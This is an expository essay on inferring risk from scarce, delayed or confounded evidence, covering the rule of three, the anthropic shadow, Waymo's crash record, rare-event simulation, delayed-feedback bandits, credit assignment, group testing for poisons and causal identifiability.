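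In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this for people who test whether an AI agent can complete a dangerous task. Even if the testers choose each test based on earlier results and stop whenever they like, the probability that an agent with a small chance of success at each step fails every test depends only on those chances and the number of tests at each step. For a task with one step and one attempt, their bound works out to the rule of three.

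The argument also applies to any two sources of data that differ only in a rare event. *Quantum enhanced rare event discovery and sampling* (2026) uses it to prove that if the event has probability Δ, every classical (non-quantum) algorithm needs a number of samples proportional to 1/Δ to tell the sources apart, so an event that is ten times rarer requires ten times as many samples.

A newcomer has to check many actions in many situations, and each action in each situation may have its own rare outcome. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (Wang, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that prepare for a world somewhat worse than the one they sampled. At the most cautious setting, the learner treats the worst possible outcome of each action as certain, so it has to find out which outcomes are possible. Drawing on earlier work, Wang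 and colleagues show that the number of samples needed grows with the number of situations times the number of actions, divided by the probability of the rarest outcome. With 100 situations, 10 actions and a rarest outcome of 1 in 1,000, that is on the order of a million samples. They also prove that a rarer outcome can increase the number of samples needed at less cautious settings, by constructing two environments that a learner with too few samples can't reliably tell apart.

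Certifying safety takes even more trials when the true risk is close to the acceptable limit. A long test will then almost certainly include some harm, so the learner has to estimate the rate of harm rather than wait for a clean record. If the limit is 1% and the true risk is 0.5%, a learner needs about 1,000 trials for an even chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the risk is under the limit. If the true risk is 0.9%, the margin is a fifth as wide, so the learner needs about 25 times as many trials, or roughly 27,000. If the true risk is exactly 1%, no number of trials is enough, because the risk isn't under the limit.

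*Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) proves that the same pattern holds for a learner that must plan a whole course of action while keeping the total harm below a fixed limit with high probability. The number of samples it needs grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the safety margin of the plans it has to compete with, and the paper proves that no method can avoid this term. The upper bound gives the learner a planner that solves the difficult optimization problem and does not count the computation this takes, so the learner is a fast reasoner in that respect. Computation saves some observations, because the learner can check every plan it considers against one set of samples instead of collecting new ones for each, but it still has to collect that set.

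Both papers also make the learner's task easier by letting it try any action in any situation any number of times, including actions that would kill it in practice.

### What survivors can learn

A learner looking back on its own life always finds that it has survived so far, however dangerous its surroundings, and some researchers think this makes the record misleading. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) makes this argument about disasters that could wipe out humanity, such as asteroid impacts and giant volcanic eruptions. Scientists estimate these risks partly from the traces of past events, but nobody would be around to find the traces of an eruption that had killed everyone. The "anthropic shadow" is the set of past disasters hidden in this way.

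In the simplest model used by Ćirković and colleagues, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Half of all possible histories then have no eruption, 5% have an eruption with survivors, and 45% have nobody left. Of every 55 histories with survivors, 5 include an eruption, so survivors would estimate the chance at 1 in 11, and the true chance is 5.5 times that. This factor grows without limit as the disaster becomes deadlier. The researchers conclude that the past can give no confidence in probability estimates for events that would certainly kill everyone. By the same reasoning, 2,995 safe drinks would prove nothing about the stream, because only a newcomer who was still alive could have counted them.

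Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this leaves out an important piece of evidence, survival itself. Suppose there are 100,000 dangerous planets, where the chance of an eruption before each generation is 1 in 2, and 100,000 safer ones, where it is 1 in 11. On both kinds, life survives one eruption in ten. After 11 generations, about 140 of the dangerous planets and 39,000 of the safer ones still have life. Of these, about 54 dangerous planets and 3,900 safer ones have had exactly one eruption.

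Survivors on a dangerous planet tend to find few eruptions, as Ćirković and colleagues point out, but there are hardly any such survivors. People who find one eruption in 11 generations are about 72 times as likely to live on a safer planet, where the true rate matches their record, as on the dangerous one. Thomas argues that these two effects generally cancel out, so a long record gives a rate close to the true one.

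Thomas also imagines Jill, a Martian who studies Earth's eruptions from a planet with no risk of extinction. She would have existed whatever happened on Earth, so the shadow can't bias her estimate, and she should conclude that the true rate is close to the recorded one. Jack, who lives on Earth, can have the same evidence, except that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason for that difference to change Jack's estimate. It doesn't matter that Jack couldn't have found a fatal eruption, because what he should believe depends on the evidence he has.

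One step in Thomas's reply is controversial, because philosophers disagree about how to treat evidence about who one is when the number of people depends on the outcome. But two online essays also reject the anthropic shadow under rival rules for such cases. *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math* treats a person as a random pick from all the people who actually exist, while *Against Anthropic Shadow* considers a rule that makes worlds with more people more likely. Thomas's reply seems convincing for the newcomer at the stream, who can apply the rule of three in the ordinary way. The main problem with lethal hazards is that most newcomers at a deadly stream die before they can apply it.

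Survivors can still be misleading evidence if they were chosen because they survived. In one of Thomas's examples, David finds ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and notes that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is almost no evidence about the diet, since he would probably have found some centenarians even if it were quite unhealthy. It would be good evidence if he had picked the ten at random when they were young and all of them had reached 100. A newcomer who asks the oldest people in a village whether the stream is safe makes the same mistake as David, unless they also ask how many other people drank from it and what happened to them.

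A group that shares news of deaths can do much better than a lone learner. If 3,000 people take one drink each from the deadly stream, there is a 95% chance that at least one of them dies, and everyone else can then stop drinking. If they drink one at a time and stop at the first death, they lose at most one person. The group needs as many trials as a lone learner, but it can finish them in a day, and the survivors can use the result even if someone dies. But the group has to notice the death and connect it to the stream. Investigators in Yunnan, in southwest China, took years to connect a series of sudden deaths with a mushroom. People who hear of no deaths may also become careless, because those who learn from experience tend to give rare events too little weight.

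### The record of self-driving cars

A fleet of self-driving cars is a group of this kind, because engineers can change the software in every car after one of them crashes. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, starts from an American road death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Measuring the fleet's death rate to within 20% would require nearly 100 deaths, and so about 8.8 billion miles of driving, which would take the same hundred cars about 400 years.

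Ten years later, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, has almost reached the smaller figure. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, whoever was at fault. The company estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance on the same kinds of roads in the same cities. If that estimate is right, Waymo's true rate is probably no more than about 15% of the human rate, even allowing for luck.

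The evidence about deaths alone is much weaker. Waymo's comparison puts deaths and serious injuries into one category, so it gives no separate death rate. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had only about three deaths over the whole distance. Even with no deaths, Waymo's distance would fall just short of the 275 million miles their test requires, and one death would raise that requirement to about 435 million.

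A record with no serious crashes starts to be useful evidence that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers once human drivers would have had about three such crashes over the same distance. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars drove 8.6 million miles without a serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 1.9. A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have a 15% chance of doing as well. In Austin, Waymo's cars drove 21 million miles without a serious crash, where human drivers would have had about 3.6, and that chance falls to 3%.

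An independent study also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for humans, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes a journalist's review of reports on 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. Many involved serious mistakes by other drivers. An earlier review, Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault*, included 24 crashes in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo.

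The rule of three assumes that the hazard stays the same across trials, which is doubtful for these cars. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out in Sataua (2026), *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles. Many of the 271 million miles therefore belong to older versions. Counting each version's miles separately might never give enough miles to show much about deaths, but pooling them assumes that no update has made the cars more dangerous.

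The miles also cover only certain roads. Analysts caution that the cars in the data drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), and Waymo's estimate for human drivers excludes freeways. The cars' excellent record on city streets was little help in predicting their failures on freeways. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. In another incident, one tried to get around Highway Patrol cars controlling traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from freeways six days later, calling them an "imminent hazard". Sataua reports that similar incidents in May had led to an earlier restriction and corrections, but the cars still drove into construction zones afterwards.

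### Getting by with fewer miles

California regulators acted on the recent freeway incidents even though, according to Waymo, nobody was hurt and nothing collided. Near misses like these are useful evidence because they are much more common than disasters. Among human drivers in Waymo's cities, crashes that injure someone are about 18 times as common as crashes that seriously injure or kill someone, so researchers need far fewer miles of driving to measure the rate of injury crashes.

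It is difficult to infer the rate of severe crashes from the rate of milder ones. If the ratio of serious crashes to injury crashes were the same for Waymo's cars as for human drivers, their 180 or so injury crashes would imply about ten serious ones, but they had only about three. Using the human ratio therefore makes the cars look more dangerous than they are. It could easily make another machine look safer than it is, for example if its sensors prevented most minor bumps but occasionally failed completely at high speed.

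Engineers can use near misses more systematically in a simulator. *Subset simulation* breaks a rare event into a chain of milder ones, each fairly likely once the previous one has happened. A simulated car might pass within two meters of a pedestrian in one run out of ten, then within one meter in a tenth of those runs, and so on through five stages to a collision. Multiplying the five chances gives a collision probability of 1 in 100,000. Engineers can estimate that probability with about 100,000 runs by starting each stage from runs that got through the previous one, while plain sampling would need 10 million, according to *SCARCE* (2026).

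But somebody has to choose the stages, and *SCARCE* notes that this takes detailed knowledge of how the failure happens. Its method instead uses a learned measure of how close each case is to failure. That could reduce the work for human experts, but the method still needs some indication of what counts as failure. No such method gives much warning of a disaster that has no milder stages, such as a software fault that turns off the brakes on an otherwise normal drive.

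Testers of AI agents use a similar shortcut when they split a dangerous task into steps and test each one separately. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a four-step task in which the agent fails ten tests at each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, testers can conclude from those 40 tests, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts at individual steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same 1% limit holds for only 10 attempts.

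This assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed at a step in real use than it was in the test, whatever has happened before. The tests don't check this assumption, and a hidden common cause can make it false. Suppose a leaked password, available 1% of the time, lets an agent through both steps of a two-step task. Treating the steps as independent gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through both with one try at each, but the real chance is 1 in 100. Estimates of accident risk in a system with several safeguards have the same problem if one cold night can disable all of them.

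Testers can also stage dangerous scenes instead of waiting for them to happen. If a child runs out from behind a parked van on 1 trip in 100,000, and the car hits the child 1% of the time, the risk is 1 in 10 million trips. It would take about 100 million ordinary trips to see ten collisions. A team with a test track and a dummy could stage the scene 1,000 times, see about ten collisions, and divide the collision rate by 100,000 to get the risk per trip. This is called *importance sampling*. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) applies it to AI agents by sampling failures more often than they would normally occur, then correcting for this. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses an approximate model to find the conditions where failures are likely, then concentrates its samples there.

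In their work on the "curse of rarity", the engineers Henry Liu and Shuo Feng explain why self-driving cars need such methods. Dangerous moments are so rare in ordinary driving that a program learning from all of it gets very little information about how to handle them. In a 2023 study with colleagues, they removed the uneventful parts from the training data and trained simulated drivers to make dangerous moves at critical moments. They found this could make testing 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast.

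However, the team with the dummy has to know that children run out from behind vans, and roughly how often. If nobody has thought of a mattress falling off a bridge, the estimated risk leaves it out, and nothing in the results shows the omission. A simulator has the same limitation, although its simulated drivers can combine the hazards it includes in ways nobody planned. A fast reasoner would probably think of the mattress, since it follows from familiar facts about bridges and traffic. It would have much more trouble with a hazard that depends on facts it has never observed, such as how a new kind of road surface behaves in freezing rain.

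Reasoning saves the most trials when the learner already has a complete description of what it is testing. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* considers a program that engineers can partly prove correct from its code. If the proof covers all but a millionth of the cases the program will meet, they need to test only that millionth. About 3,000 runs there without a failure, instead of three billion, would show that the program fails at most once in a billion runs overall. If the proof left out less than a billionth of the cases, they wouldn't need to run the program at all. A fast reasoner should be very good at finding such proofs. But a proof about a car also needs a description of the road and everyone on it, and it doesn't cover anything the description leaves out.

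## Theorems on late consequences

The rule of three applies only to trials whose results have arrived. Suppose the stream's poison takes a year to kill. A newcomer who has just finished 2,995 drinks over two years and nine months has results for only the first 1,900, and any of the other 1,095 may already have been fatal. The delay also makes credit assignment harder, because if the newcomer falls ill, the cause could be the stream or anything else they ate, drank or touched over the past year. Still, waiting for results does surprisingly little harm, provided that no single mistake is too harmful.

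### Waiting for the result

Most theorems about delayed feedback concern *bandit problems*, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several actions and sees only the reward for the action it picked. *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* (Joulani, György and Szepesvári, 2013) shows that the effect of delay depends on how the rewards are generated. Delay adds a limited amount to the regret in *stochastic* problems, where each action's rewards vary by chance around a fixed average, but multiplies the regret in *adversarial* problems, where an opponent may change the rewards in every round.

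A farmer might choose each day between two feeds for the hens. The worse feed means one fewer egg a day, but its effect shows only 30 days later. Joulani and colleagues let any method that works with immediate results choose the feed. If the method needs a result that hasn't arrived, the farmer keeps giving the same feed until one does. Any result for that feed will do, because they all vary around the same average. The farmer may therefore give the worse feed for up to 30 extra days, losing at most 30 eggs however long the farm runs.

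Against an opponent, the results for an action are no longer interchangeable, so Joulani and colleagues run several copies of the method in rotation. A delay of 99 rounds requires 100 copies, and each makes a choice, then waits for the result while the others take their turns. Each copy learns from only a hundredth of the rounds, and since regret typically grows as the square root of the number of rounds, the 100 copies together have ten times the regret of one copy without delay.

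At the time, theorists had proved this multiplication unavoidable only for learners who also see the rewards the other actions would have given. In bandit problems, it turned out to be avoidable. *Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best possible regret against an opponent grows as √(*KT*) + √*D*, leaving out constants and logarithms, where *K* is the number of actions, *T* the number of rounds and *D* the sum of all the delays. With 100 actions, a million rounds and a delay of 99, this comes to about 20,000, compared with 100,000 for the rotating copies and 10,000 with no delay. Delay therefore adds to regret, as it does in stochastic problems, but here the added amount keeps growing with the number of rounds instead of staying fixed.

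The same paper presents a method that comes close to the best regret in both kinds of problem without requiring advance information about which kind it is. With this method, the delay makes the farmer lose roughly 15 eggs, which is the loss from alternating the two feeds for the first 30 days. If either feed is equally likely to be the better one, no method, however fast its reasoning, can lose fewer on average, because no results arrive during those 30 days.

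Schlisselberg, Zhang and Mansour (2026), in *Near-Optimal Stochastic Linear Bandits with Delay*, study learners who can generalize from one action to another, where each action is described by *n* features, such as the amounts of *n* ingredients in a feed. They prove that if the length of the delay is unrelated to the size of the loss, delay adds only about its average length to the regret, however many features there are. An earlier bound multiplied the average delay by *n*^(3/2), or about 32 for ten features. But if the delay depends on how bad the result is, the regret it adds must grow with √*n*, because the results that arrive first are not typical and the learner uses them to judge all the other actions. This seems a realistic worry for poisons, since mild and severe effects often appear at different times.

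*Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* (2026) finds that delay adds the same √*D* term to regret when actions lie on a continuous scale, such as doses, and similar actions have similar effects. Its method needs a limit on the total delay in advance to get the best regret against an opponent, and a newcomer with an unknown food would not have one. *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation* (2025) gives lower bounds that combine the delay with the logarithm of the number of candidate rules. Prior knowledge that rules out most of the candidates should therefore also reduce the regret caused by delay.

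### When the repeated action can kill

These bounds assume that the loss from any one round is limited. Suppose instead that a mushroom gives anyone who eats it a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying 30 days later. A newcomer who copies the farmer eats it every day until the first result arrives, and those 30 meals carry a 3% chance of death. Someone who dies loses all the days that would have followed, so the expected loss is about 3% of the newcomer's remaining life, whether that is one year or fifty. A loss of thirty eggs, by contrast, becomes a smaller share of the total the longer the farm runs.

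The newcomer could instead eat one mushroom and then live on other food for 30 days. This limits the risk to that of a single meal, but each trial takes a month. Ruling out a 1 in 1,000 risk with 2,995 trials would take about 250 years. The method also requires other food that the newcomer already knows is safe. And if the harm builds up over many meals, as it does in chronic cassava poisoning, a single meal may have no noticeable effect.

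### Delays that keep growing

If delays grow without limit, even a learner who can recover from every mistake may be unable to tell good predictions from lucky ones. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, show this with a series of fair coins. A forecaster predicts the first coin once, the second ten times, the third 100 times and so on, making all the predictions about each coin before seeing how it lands. The best forecast is always 50%. If the penalty is the square of the error, this forecast loses a quarter of a point each time, or about 278 points over the 1,111 predictions about the first four coins. A gambler who always predicts heads with certainty does better than this if the fourth coin lands heads, losing at most 111 points, and worse if it lands tails, losing at least 1,000.

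At every point, about 90% of the predictions so far are about the latest coin, so a gambler who always predicts heads can get far ahead of the best forecaster with one lucky guess. If a second gambler always predicts tails, one of the two gets ahead on every coin. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no forecaster can make its average regret against both gamblers go to zero. The best forecaster is doing nothing wrong here, so regret is a bad measure of its skill.

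A weaker guarantee holds for EvOp, Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm for choosing among a list of forecasters. EvOp compares the forecasters on only some of their predictions. After counting one prediction, it waits for the answer before counting another, so each coin counts at most once. If one forecaster on the list always makes the best possible predictions and all the answers eventually arrive, EvOp's predictions become as good as that forecaster's, but this can take extremely long. At one prediction a day, the first seven coins would take about 3,000 years to provide only seven independent results.

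Garrabrant and colleagues started from the problem of predicting the results of computations too large to run, such as where a ball ends up in a large simulated environment, by watching smaller ones. This problem is unusual because faster computing would shorten the wait for results. A fast reasoner could run the large computation, but it couldn't do the same for a liver, which nobody knows how to simulate.

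### Finding the action responsible

Once a late result arrives, the learner must still work out what caused it. In *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trace this problem to the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. He pointed out in 1961 that a final success, such as winning a chess game, follows from a vast number of decisions, and asked how to divide the credit among them.

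*Align-RUDDER* (Patil, Hofmarcher and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that picks up a key, later unlocks a door with it, and finally receives a treasure. Suppose the agent crosses an empty room between unlocking the door and getting the treasure. If it credits only its most recent action, it will learn to cross empty rooms. If it also credits unlocking the door, but not picking up the key, it may go straight to the door next time without the key. People can make the same kind of mistake when they blame an illness on their last meal, although rats can link an illness to food they ate hours earlier.

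Older learning methods do better than this, but they slow down badly as the delay grows. One kind passes credit back one step at a time, moving the estimated value of each action part of the way towards the estimate for the next. If it moves a tenth of the way each time, the first credit to reach an action ten steps from the end is one ten-billionth of the treasure's value. Another kind waits for the end and credits every action with the whole result. Useless actions then get credit whenever the agent succeeds for other reasons, and the learner needs many episodes to average this out.

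*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) turns the problem into a prediction task, using a technique called *return decomposition*. The learner first collects finished episodes and their final results. It then trains a neural network with a memory to predict the final result at every step from everything that has happened so far.

Suppose the treasure is worth 100 and the agent finds it in 10% of episodes, so the prediction starts at 10. If the agent succeeds 40% of the time once it has the key, the prediction rises to 40 when it picks up the key. The prediction stays there while the agent wanders, and reaches 100 when the agent unlocks the door. The learner treats each change in the prediction as an immediate reward: 30 for picking up the key, 60 for unlocking the door and nothing for wandering. These rewards and the initial 10 add up to 100, and a final correction makes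 up for any errors in the predictions. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that moving the reward this way doesn't change which policies are best.

If the agent picks up the key and then drops it down a well, the prediction falls from 40 to 0. Picking up the key still receives a credit of 30, even though the episode fails, and dropping it receives a credit of −40.

In one test of RUDDER, an agent could run away from a time bomb for small immediate rewards, or approach it, at a small penalty per step, for an even chance of a large reward at the end. RUDDER learned the better choice faster than the other methods at every delay tested, and its lead over methods that assign credit step by step appeared to grow exponentially with the delay. The advantage was much smaller on 52 Atari games, most of which were not chosen for their long delays. RUDDER learned faster than a standard method on 32 of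 them and more slowly on 20.

RUDDER needs finished episodes, including some in which the late outcome occurred. For a poison that takes a year to act, it needs records of people who ate the poison at least a year ago, some of whom fell ill. A fast reasoner could probably learn more from such records than anyone else, because finding the pattern takes only computation, but it can't use a record until a year after the person ate the poison. RUDDER's network also assigns credit to whatever predicts the outcome, which isn't always what caused it.

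This method also needs many examples. Patil and colleagues tested it on a simple task with a key and a chest, and with two to ten training episodes it detected only 46% of the important actions on average. Their own method detected 96%. It lines up a few successful demonstrations, much as biologists line up related proteins, and looks for the steps they share. But someone has to provide the demonstrations, so the learner needs a kind of mentor. Other methods are simpler. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes one that gives every step an equal share of the final result.

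A learner that chooses its own actions can arrange them to make it easier to tell which action produced which result. Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, consider a learner that sees only the total reward arriving in each round, without knowing which actions produced it. Their method repeats one action for a long stretch, so that most of the reward arriving comes from that action, and discards the results from a transition period between phases of testing. If the learner knows the average delay, its regret is only slightly higher than it would be if each reward were labeled with its action. They note that a learner that could only watch would be unable to solve the problem without further information.

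*Bandit Online Learning with Unknown Delays* (Li, Chen and Giannakis, 2019) covers an easier case, in which the learner knows which action caused a loss but not when it took that action. For example, it knows which food made it ill but not which meal. Even if an opponent chooses the losses, the learner's average regret goes to zero over time, provided no delay exceeds some fixed limit.

### Twenty foods and a slow poison

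Long stretches become impractical when the delay is a year. Suppose exactly one of 20 foods is poisonous, and anyone who eats it falls ill at some unpredictable time within the next year and then recovers. A lone taster with a safe staple diet could add one new food each year. In the worst case, this takes 19 years, because if none of the first 19 foods causes illness, the last must be poisonous.

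The taster can save time by testing the foods in groups. Eating ten of the foods in the first year shows which ten include the poisonous one, eating five of that group in the second year narrows it to five, and so on. This takes at most five years, but the taster could fall ill four times instead of once, so it would be a terrible plan if the poison were deadly.

Five tasters can finish in one year. They number the foods from 1 to 20, and each taster takes a different value from 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Each food number is the sum of exactly one set of these values, and the tasters with those values eat that food.

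| Taster's value | Foods eaten |
|---|---|
| 16 | 16 to 20 |
| 8 | 8 to 15 |
| 4 | 4 to 7, 12 to 15, 20 |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15, 18, 19 |
| 1 | All odd numbers |

At the end of the year, they add up the values of the tasters who fell ill. If these are 8, 4 and 1, food 13 caused the illness.

Using five tasters saves time but causes more illness, since food 15 would make four of them ill. With the same one-year wait, six tasters could keep the number who fall ill to at most two, and 19 tasters, each eating a single food, could keep it to at most one. If the poison were deadly, a group might well prefer to use more tasters.

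The plan for five works only if the effect is certain. If food 13 makes only 80% of the people who eat it ill, all three of its eaters fall ill only 51% of the time. If the taster with value 4 stays well, the total is 9, so the group throws out food 9, which is harmless, and keeps eating food 13. If each taster also has a 10% chance of a similar illness from some other cause, the group gets the right total only about 45% of the time. Adding tasters can compensate for the uncertain effect. With three tasters on each diet and no other source of illness, the group can count a diet as harmful if any of the three falls ill, and it will correctly identify food 13 98% of the time.

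Two foods that do harm only in combination cause a different failure. If the culprits are foods 5 and 10, nobody eats both, so nobody falls ill and all 20 foods look safe. If they are foods 6 and 12, only the taster with value 4 eats both, and the group blames food 4, which is harmless. There are 190 possible pairs, but five tasters can produce only 32 different patterns of illness. Even a fast reasoner that found the best possible diets would need at least eight tasters to tell all the pairs apart in one year.

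### Early signs

A learner may not have to wait for the illness if an earlier sign helps predict it. Esposito, Masoudian and colleagues (2023), in *Delayed Bandits*, study a learner who sees a sign right after each action, such as the result of a health check, and the loss only later. If the average loss after each sign stays the same over time, the regret grows as √((*K* + min(*S*, *d*))*T*), where *K* is the number of actions, *S* is the number of possible signs, *d* is the delay in rounds and *T* is the total number of rounds. Without the signs, it grows as √((*K* + *d*)*T*). With 20 foods, a delay of 365 days and a blood test with three possible results, the test cuts the regret to about a quarter.

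The signs stop helping if there are more of them than rounds of delay, or if an opponent can change what they lead to. They also don't help at first, because Esposito and colleagues' method relies on a sign only after observing enough of the outcomes that followed it. With a fixed delay of 365 days, the method needs 365 outcomes for each sign, and each of those outcomes takes the full 365 days to arrive.

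Once people know how an early sign relates to a later outcome, they can use the sign to judge actions nobody has tried before. *Non-Stationary Delayed Bandits with Intermediate Observations* (2020) gives the example of a website that recommends books. The popularity of each book changes over time, but the chance that someone who downloads a book will read it stays the same. People who know which blood results lead to liver failure could likewise test a new root within weeks, and drug developers look for such signs because full trials take so long. But the model assumes that the loss depends only on the sign and not on the action that led to it, so a root that damages the nerves but leaves the blood test normal would pass as safe.

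Knowing how a poison works can reduce the tasting needed even further. If the group knows that the poison occurs in only one plant family, and four of the 20 foods belong to it, two tasters are enough to identify the poisonous food in a year. If the group also knows how to detect the poison in food, nobody has to taste anything. Without such knowledge or an early sign, even a fast reasoner has to wait for the poison to act, however many trials it runs at once.

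## Theorems on confounded causes

A learner can avoid both the danger and the wait by studying people who ate a food long ago. But those people chose their own meals, and whatever led them to eat the food may also have made them ill.

### A harmless berry with a bad record

Suppose 1,000 travelers each spend a month in a valley, half of them in the fever season. A harmless red berry ripens only in that season, and most travelers eat it when they find it. Fever kills 20% of those who come in the fever season and 2% of those who come at other times.

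| | Ate the berry | Of these, died | Did not eat it | Of these, died |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever season | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Rest of the year | 0 | – | 500 | 10 (2%) |
| Whole year | 400 | 80 (20%) | 600 | 30 (5%) |

A newcomer who sees only the bottom row would probably conclude that the berry is deadly, because those who ate it died four times as often as those who didn't. The confounder is the season, which brings both the berry and the fever.

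Other worlds could produce the same bottom row. The berry might be a poison that raises the risk of death from 5% to 20% in any season. Or it might be a medicine. Suppose that nobody dies outside the fever season, and that during it fever kills 30% of people who don't eat the berry and 20% of those who do. Then 80 of the 400 eaters and 30 of the other 600 people could die, as before. The newcomer should avoid the berry if it is a poison and look for it if it is a medicine, but can't tell which it is from the bottom row.

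The missing information is what would happen if someone intervened, and the computer scientist Judea Pearl popularized a notation for it. P(death | berry) is the probability of death among people who happened to eat the berry, which is 20% in all three worlds. P(death | do(berry)) is the probability of death if someone made every traveler eat it, whatever the season. This probability differs between the worlds, and so does P(death | do(no berry)).

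| World | Deaths if everyone has to eat the berry | Deaths if nobody may eat it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 11% | 11% |
| Poison | 20% | 5% |
| Medicine | 10% | 15% |

*Causal Inference with Unobserved Confounding* (Sood and Shah, 2026) gives the example of someone who is sick on half of all days, and who sees a doctor the next day 80% of the time when sick and 20% of the time when well. Of the days before a visit, 80% are therefore sick days. If a friend pays this person $100 to see the doctor whether sick or not, the figure drops to 50%. A model in which doctor visits cause sickness fits the original records perfectly, but wrongly predicts that the figure will stay at 80%. The order of events rules that model out, but it doesn't help with the berry, because the season comes first and death comes last in all three worlds.

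Confounding can also make a dangerous thing look safe. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an imaginary drug whose takers survive 74% of the time, compared with 32% for other patients. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. A quarter of the patients have a natural resistance to the disease. With the drug, all of these patients survive and all the others die. Doctors give it mostly to patients with high blood pressure, a symptom that only resistant patients have. The doctors are choosing well, but a newcomer who imitated them by giving patients the drug, without knowing how they chose, would kill people.

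### What observation leaves open

Following Pearl, Bareinboim and colleagues sort causal questions into three layers. The first, seeing, covers which things go together. The second, doing, covers what would happen if someone intervened. The third, imagining, covers questions such as whether a particular dead traveler would have lived if they had not eaten the berry. A newcomer deciding what to eat mainly needs answers to questions in the second layer.

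Their *causal hierarchy theorem* covers systems without feedback loops, where each variable depends on some of the others and on background chance. For almost all such systems, complete knowledge of one layer leaves some questions in the next layer unanswered. "Almost all" means that a system drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of being an exception.

Whatever the true system is, observations alone never fully determine what would happen if someone changed a variable. If some variables in the true system are statistically dependent, there is always a rival system that produces the same observations because a single hidden factor sets every variable. In that rival, changing one variable never changes another. If the variables in the true system are independent, there is a rival that produces the same observations even though one of its variables affects another.

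Bareinboim and colleagues point out that neither more computing time nor more data from the lower layer can fill this gap, so the theorem applies fully to a fast reasoner. The theorem describes a learner that knows nothing about how the system works. Even a little such knowledge can settle many questions, so they warn against reading the theorem as a general ban on inferring causes from observation.

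Emadi (2026), in *The Causal Description Gap*, measures how much causal information is missing in bits, where one bit answers one yes-or-no question. The construction with hidden confounders has *m* separate modules, and each can stand for one food and one symptom. In two different worlds, half of all people eat the food and the symptom appears in half of the eaters and half of the others, so the food looks harmless in both.

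In the dangerous world, half of the people avoid the food and half eat it. Of those who avoid it, half get the symptom anyway and half would get it only from the food. Of those who eat it, half never get the symptom and half get it only from the food. If everyone ate the food, three quarters of people would have the symptom, and if nobody did, one quarter would. In the second world, the food causes the symptom in some people and prevents it in just as many others, so half of the population would have it whether everyone or nobody ate the food.

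Each module therefore leaves one bit unknown, so *m* modules leave *m* bits unknown, however many people the learner watches. With 20 foods, more than a million combinations of dangerous and neutral foods fit the records equally well. If all of them are equally likely, a fast reasoner has less than a one in a million chance of guessing the right one, even if it knows which food could cause which symptom and that a hidden factor affects each pair. But the learner could find all 20 bits in a single experiment by giving a large group all the foods and counting how many people get each symptom.

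Emadi also gives a construction where the missing information grows with the square of the number of variables. A river, ten springs and ten wells can illustrate it. The springs are clean whenever the river is, and each well is clean only if the river and every spring connected to it are clean. An observer sees either that everything is clean or that everything is foul, so can't tell which of the 100 possible connections exist. Deliberately fouling one spring many times shows which wells it feeds. Ten such experiments reveal all the connections, and in the worst case no strategy can do it with fewer.

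### An error that more data cannot shrink

In the harmless valley, the berry has no effect on survival, but the death rate is 15 percentage points higher among eaters than among non-eaters. With records of 100 travelers, the newcomer's estimate of that difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. The margin falls to about 4 points with 1,000 travelers and 0.4 with 100,000. More records therefore make the newcomer more certain of an estimate of the berry's effect that is wrong by 15 points. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) distinguishes statistical uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from causal unidentifiability, which can remain even with infinite data.

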